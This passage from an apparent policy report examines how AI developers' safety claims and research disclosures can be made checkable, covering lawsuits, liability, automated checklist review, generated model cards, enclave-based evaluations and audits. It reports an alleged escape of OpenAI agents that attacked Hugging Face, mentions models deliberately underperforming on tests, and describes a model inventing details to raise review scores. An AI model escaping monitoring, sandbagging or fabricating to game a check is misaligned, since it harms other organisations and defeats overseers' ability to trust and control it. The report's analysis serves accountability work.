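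California has, however, sued OpenAI over its public assurances. The state opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). It filed the lawsuit on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (ABC News, 2026).

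The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models in secure environments with robust monitoring. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If that is true, outsiders had little chance of discovering that the assurances were wrong until the agents attacked another company.

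The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. The allegations remain unproven.

The Florida Attorney General's Office had already sued OpenAI in June under a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. PPC Land (2026) reports that the claims include fraudulent misrepresentation and that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation. That amount is a hundredth of SB 53's maximum, but Florida's law is not limited to catastrophic risk, and a widely used product can lead to many violations.

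US federal law also bans deceptive business practices in general. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that ban and can demand documents and testimony while it investigates a company. An investigation does not mean the FTC has found any statement false.

### Does liability improve statements?

Liability gives developers a reason not to lie, but it can also give them a reason to say less. Suppose a developer considers promising to withhold any model that scores above 60% on a certain test until outsiders have reviewed it. If it has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of breaking this promise by mistake and paying the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000. A statement that it "may consider" an outside review would be almost impossible to break. Under the bill's original $10 million maximum, the expected fine for the specific promise would have been $1 million, giving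 the developer more reason to keep the promise but also more reason to avoid making it.

The good-faith exception does not solve this problem, because it covers honest and reasonable mistakes in describing a risk but not honest mistakes in following the developer's framework. The dispute over risk tiers shows how a specific promise can leave a company open to challenge. The Midas Project could check OpenAI's system cards against a framework that specified four categories and three tiers. If OpenAI had promised only to assess serious risks, the group would have had much less to check them against.

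SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, with each new frontier model, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators, so saying nothing can lead to a fine. But the law does not specify how detailed the summaries must be. Vague reassurance also carries some risk, because SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones. California's suit under its older laws likewise targets broad assurances about monitoring and secure testing, rather than a wrong number in a system card.

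Candid warnings can also create legal risk. In November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies for an injunction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings against them, including the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". A lawyer who read it might well advise a client to avoid such estimates, but saying less would not necessarily have kept a company out of court. The non-profits also sued Meta, quoting a much vaguer remark by Mark Zuckerberg about "many important concerns", and they rely on actual incidents as well as statements.

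Nobody appears to have measured whether SB 53 has made developers' statements more or less specific. Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments weakened them, but did not separate the effect of the law from other causes.

What a company can be held liable for probably matters as much as the size of the fine. The non-profits also quote Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning comes from a registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares to the public. Under US securities law, a company can be liable for leaving a material risk out of that document, so it has a reason to name risks. A ban on false statements alone would not give it that reason.

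## What makes a statement more informative or easier to check?

Penalties are one way to discourage empty or false statements. Conferences and developers can also change what authors have to write and who checks it. These changes range from ones used at a whole conference to proposals that nobody has fully tried.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Failure it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Running authors' code against their declarations | One conference, 36 papers | Inaccurate |
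| A language model that reviews checklist answers | One conference, 234 submissions, no control group | Templated, sometimes inaccurate |
| Model cards written by software | Two evaluations of about 50 cards each | Templated, but may add inaccurate text |
| Reviewers' checks of logs and scores | Timings from five reviewers | Inaccurate |
| Proof that a test ran on a particular model | Working prototypes | Unverifiable |
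| Outside audits with confidential access | Current practice reaches the lowest of four proposed levels | Unverifiable and inaccurate |
| Machine-readable system cards | Proposal only | Templated |

### Checks on authors' answers

The strongest evidence comes from STAI-X 2026, where an AI agent compared authors' declarations with their code. All ten teams with problems updated their code afterwards, four added data, and one corrected its checklist. Dong and colleagues report that the conference kept papers with unresolved problems out of its proceedings, which gave the teams a good reason to cooperate. In later repeat audits of these ten papers, the agent took a median of 40 minutes per paper.

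Declarations can also cause a checker to miss a problem. One paper declared that a table came from saved results. In three audits with this declaration, the agent assembled the table from the saved files and looked no further. In one audit without it, the agent traced the numbers back to the original data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* describes a NeurIPS 2024 trial of a lighter check, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 read only the paper and the checklist answers with their justifications. Authors volunteered 234 submissions, covering 184 papers. For each of the 15 checklist questions, the model gave comments and a rating of "no concerns" or "needs improvement". Only the authors saw the results.

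Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. Most planned changes were to the form. Among 35 survey responses that described changes, 14 mentioned better justifications, six more detail about experiments, data or computing, and two correcting a wrong answer. Authors submitted the same paper twice in 40 cases, changing at least one justification in 39 and at least one answer in 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length, but the trial did not establish whether the extra words were informative.

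The ratings did little to show which papers needed work, because every submission received eight to 13 "needs improvement" ratings. On the ethics question, ratings varied about as much between repeated runs on one paper as between different papers. Of 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 excessive strictness. In one case, the assistant misread a discussion of "interpretability" as evidence that the study involved human subjects. In another, it confirmed that a question about theory didn't apply but still suggested that the authors outline their statistical assumptions, which would pad a correct short answer.

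The assistant's scores were also easy to inflate. The team had a second model rewrite the justifications, allowing three attempts per paper and leaving the papers unchanged. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The second model invented a description of the hardware in one case and a placeholder address for the code in another, and the assistant accepted both. Today's models would misread fewer papers, and an agent that opens links would detect a missing repository, but no model can tell from the text alone that the authors never used the computer they describe.

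### Do automatic cards add information?

Software can also write the whole statement. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CardGen, which fills in a model card by answering 31 questions. For each question, a language model predicts which sections of the model's paper and code documentation are relevant, retrieves passages from them and writes an answer. Human raters then compared CardGen's cards for 50 models with cards that people had written.

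| Card written by | Completeness | Accuracy | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.9 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| CardGen with Claude 3 Opus | 7.3 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| CardGen with GPT-4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| CardGen with GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| CardGen with Llama 2 7B | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Including the three other models tested, the scores for each quality add up to 36, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 8, so they are almost certainly average ranks among eight versions of each card, with 8 as the best. The human-written cards ranked near the bottom for completeness but narrowly first for accuracy. The ranks don't show how many errors any card contained. Length probably helped CardGen, whose cards typically exceeded 4,000 words, while the human-written ones were unusually concise.

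A separate test measured how well the retrieved passages supported CardGen's text. With Claude 3 Opus, the summary of results scored 85 out of 100 and the section on bias, risks and limitations scored 71. With Llama 2 70B, the scores were 64 and 32. The section on risks scored lower than the summary of results with all seven models. Papers often say little about risks, so the models may have generated plausible ones that the papers didn't mention.

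*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) found a similar pattern with its own tool. Of 48 generated cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. The generated cards matched the originals least well on caveats and recommendations. The tool's most useful source was the paper about the model, which many models lack. It was tested only on popular models with cards of at least 1,000 words, so it would probably do worse on the poorly documented models that need it most. Larger benchmarks may settle this, such as *MetaGAI*, which was built because earlier ones covered too few cards and types of model.

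Automatic cards reduce boilerplate when the facts exist but are scattered across a paper and its files. If the developer never published the facts, automatic cards are likely to contain more boilerplate, which may be harder to recognise among correct details. Liu and colleagues themselves worry that cards will become too alike and that CardGen will repeat exaggerated claims from the source papers.

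A better tool would mark missing information, as Toma and colleagues' second tool does. It reorganises existing cards and writes "Not available" wherever the original has no information. Developers could then fill in those sections themselves, and readers would at least know what was missing.

Software can complete author checklists even faster. Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckSupport* that their program selects and completes a reporting checklist for a manuscript in 12.5 seconds on average, with 88% of items correct. At that rate, a 16-item form would have about two errors. If errors were independent, only 13% (0.88¹⁶) of forms would be entirely correct. Authors who check the answers would still save time, but those who don't would submit answers that nobody had considered.

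### Logs and scores that reviewers can check

Reviewers could catch some wrong numbers even if the authors keep most of their code private. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose two checks:

- Authors submit the logs that their software recorded during the experiments, and a reviewer compares them with the results in the paper.
- Authors submit their model's predictions and the program that scores them, and a reviewer runs the program to see whether it produces the reported score.

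If a paper reports an accuracy of 91.3% but the scoring program gives 89.3%, the reviewer can ask about the difference before the conference accepts the paper. Each paper would then carry a public label marking its logs and scores as consistent, inconsistent, inconclusive or unavailable. Authors could ask for an exemption, for example because their data are private, but would have to justify it.

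Five experienced reviewers tried the second check on two example programs. The short one took about 5 minutes and the long one 45 minutes to an hour. If one experienced reviewer checked each paper at a conference with 5,000 papers, the total would be between about 400 and 5,000 hours. The trial measured only time, so it doesn't show how many errors reviewers would find.

Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the files. The checks would also miss a model trained on the test questions, because its predictions would still produce the reported score. Such checks are best at catching honest mistakes, but they would also make fraud harder to commit and to excuse. The computer vision conference CVPR introduced optional log uploads in 2026, but mainly to track how much computing power researchers use.

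A third, simpler proposed check is for a reviewer to open each code link before the conference starts and confirm that it leads to the expected software. This would expose empty repositories, but it wouldn't show whether the code was complete.

### Proof that a test ran on a particular model

Outsiders can rarely repeat a safety test on a commercial model. The developer won't hand over the model, and the evaluator may not want to reveal the questions because they could end up in the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run the test without revealing the model to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. It uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

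1. The developer and evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts an enclave on a rented machine.
2. The chip computes a hash of each piece of software that the enclave loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of software they trust.
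4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts them without showing either side the other's material.
5. Both sides approve the code. Either can hide parts of its own, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

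In the pilot, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had processed before. The questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, a collection of prompts on hazards such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

The pilot did not fully meet the requirements in steps 3 and 5. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or limit it to the agreed operations, and AVERI accepted this. No outsider could rebuild the operating system exactly to confirm its hash. Google's own services signed and verified the report on the enclave. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require, and they also had to trust the chip makers. The pilot also used a small model, and the largest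 models would need many linked machines.

*Double Blind Evals* is mainly about secrecy between two parties. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, add a record that the public can check. After the test, the enclave signs and publishes

record = hash(model), hash(test code), hash(test questions), result

If the developer later changes the model, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. Users could also receive, with each answer, a signed confirmation that it came from the tested model. A company that tested one version and sold another could not produce a matching confirmation.

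Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They state that it cost 21.7 times as much as running a model on a graphics processor, but the prices they give, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, differ by a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure compares ordinary processors with graphics processors and leaves out the cost of the enclave. Newer graphics processors have built-in enclaves, and Trask and colleagues, citing the chip maker NVIDIA, put the computing overhead of their system at under 5%. They now consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle.

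Cryptography can make a claim checkable without relying on a chip maker. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that doesn't reveal them. It then proves that the weights matching this commitment produce the claimed value on given test data. An auditor can verify this without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. But the test data are public in this design, so it doesn't suit secret test questions. According to Schnabl and colleagues, an earlier system of this type was orders of magnitude slower than enclaves.

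Even a perfect proof establishes only that a particular test gave a particular result on a particular model. The test may be too easy, the testers may not have brought out the model's best performance, or the model may deliberately underperform. A developer could also test many versions and publish only the best result. According to a study that Trask and colleagues cite, one leading company did this with 27 versions on a popular leaderboard. A public record would prevent selective publication only if developers had to log every test. A technical proof also can't show that a low score makes the model safe to release, or that the people in a dataset gave their consent.

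### Outside audits and machine-readable cards

An auditor could examine some of what a technical proof leaves out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's claims and to judge its practices as a whole, including its security and how it uses models internally. They describe four levels of auditing and recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, for all leading developers. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

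Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone isn't enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details secret and the public would need experts to interpret the rest. They also want audits, but an audit gives readers a second statement, which could also be vague or mistaken, rather than a way to check the original claim. To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also propose an oversight body modelled on the one for financial auditors in the United States.

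Their most practical idea for system cards is that a finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. For example, a test result could apply only to version 2.1 of a model with its safeguards on. This would be much easier if system cards had fixed fields that software could read, such as the model version, the number of attempts, the score and the threshold. The items in the STREAM reporting standard would be a good starting list of fields.

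If model cards had fixed fields, a program could find every card without a threshold or list each difference between two editions. It would also be less likely to overlook information, as the tool used in the large count of Hugging Face cards probably did. Fixed fields would only make gaps easier to find, though, and a developer could still enter a false number or write "proprietary" in every field.

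### Four statements rewritten

Authors can make many statements easier to check without any new technology. All the examples below are invented. The first is a typical consent statement: "All participants gave informed consent." A checkable version might read:

> "The Northfield University review board approved this study (protocol 2026-118). We recruited 212 adults, who signed the form in Appendix C allowing us to publish their answers without names. Nine people later withdrew, and we deleted their answers. We also used 1,300 comments from a public forum and did not ask the commenters for consent."

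A reader can ask the ethics board about the protocol, read the consent form, and check that the dataset contains answers from 203 people. The signatures are private, so outsiders can't confirm that each person signed. Even careful researchers leave out such details. The report on the NeurIPS checklist trial names the university board that approved the trial and mentions written consent, but gives no protocol number.

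A typical availability statement is "Data and code are available on reasonable request." The rewrite borrows from the STAI-X checklist, which asks for the command behind each result, the expected running time and an acceptable margin of error:

> "The repository contains our code and 4,000 of the 5,200 images. The command on its first page recreates Table 2 in 25 minutes on one graphics processor. With the public images alone, accuracy should be 81.4%, give or take 0.3 points, compared with 83.0% in the paper. The hospital's licence, which is also in the repository, does not allow us to share the other images."

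The reader can count the images, run the command and read the licence. If the command gives 75%, either the statement or the files are wrong. Only someone with the hospital's images can check the 83.0% figure, but the statement makes this clear.

For competing interests, authors often write "The authors declare no competing interests." Suppose they had tested a product from a company called Fernmoor AI:

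> "In the 36 months before submission, Lind received a $40,000 grant from Fernmoor AI, and Osei worked there until March 2025. Marsh had no job, funding or joint publication with any AI company in that period. Fernmoor read a draft but had no right to change it. Our agreement with the company is in Appendix D."

The grant may appear on the company's website and the job on Osei's CV. The sentence about Marsh is a denial, but one joint paper with a company researcher would refute it. A consulting contract might never become public.

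The safety statement comes from a developer's system card: "We tested the model extensively and found no significant risk of misuse."

> "From 3 to 14 August 2026, Alder Evaluations tried to get past the biology safeguards of version 2.1, the version we released. It tried each of 60 requests ten times. Two of the 600 attempts succeeded. We fixed both weaknesses, and none of another 600 attempts succeeded. We had decided in advance to delay the release if any of this second set succeeded. We paid Alder, which has published its own report. Appendix F contains one request with the dangerous details removed."

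A reader can compare this with Alder's report and ask Alder to confirm the dates, version and counts. The reader can also use the counts to estimate an upper limit on the success rate. If all 600 attempts were independent, zero successes would put that limit at about 0.5% with 95% confidence (3/600). But ten attempts at the same request are not independent. If only the 60 requests count as independent, the limit is about 5% (3/60).

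The extra work would be modest for authors who have kept good records. These are rough estimates:

| Statement | Extra time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 20 to 30 minutes | Finding the protocol number and removing names from the form |
| Availability | 2 to 4 hours | Running the command on a clean machine |
| Competing interests | 15 to 30 minutes per author | Checking dates and grants |
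| Safety | 1 to 2 hours | Agreeing the wording with the outside testers |

The safety estimate leaves out the testing, which could take weeks. A developer that has not done the testing can't truthfully write the longer statement, but "We did not test this" would be more useful to readers than the original statement.

### Do more forms mean more box-ticking?

Authors already leave required explanations blank and answer every question the same way, so longer forms could easily make things worse. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that someone who fabricated results can tick "yes" on every item, and that a more thorough form wouldn't make this any harder. The paper concludes that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", but a tick doesn't prove intention either.

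The objection is strongest for questions whose answers nobody uses. At STAI-X, the agent needed authors' answers to find and run their code, so a false answer could cause a visible failure. One team had listed as available some scripts that were missing from its files. After the agent noticed, the team supplied the scripts and corrected its checklist. A "code available: yes" box would have been easier to complete, but the agent could not have used it to work out which scripts to look for.

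Conferences could make room for such questions by dropping those that nearly everyone answers "yes", such as whether the paper describes its method. In purely theoretical papers, one sentence could replace the answers to the questions on data and participants. The rewritten statements require no extra forms, because each replaces a sentence that authors already have to write.

Conferences could check only a sample of papers. In the invented comparison of vague, false and accurate statements, checking a random 5% of papers would be enough to make a false statement take up more of its authors' time than an accurate one (19 hours against 13), provided the checks always detected it. But checkers can't refute a vague statement, so conferences also need to ask for specific details, such as the protocol number, the command or the number of attempts.
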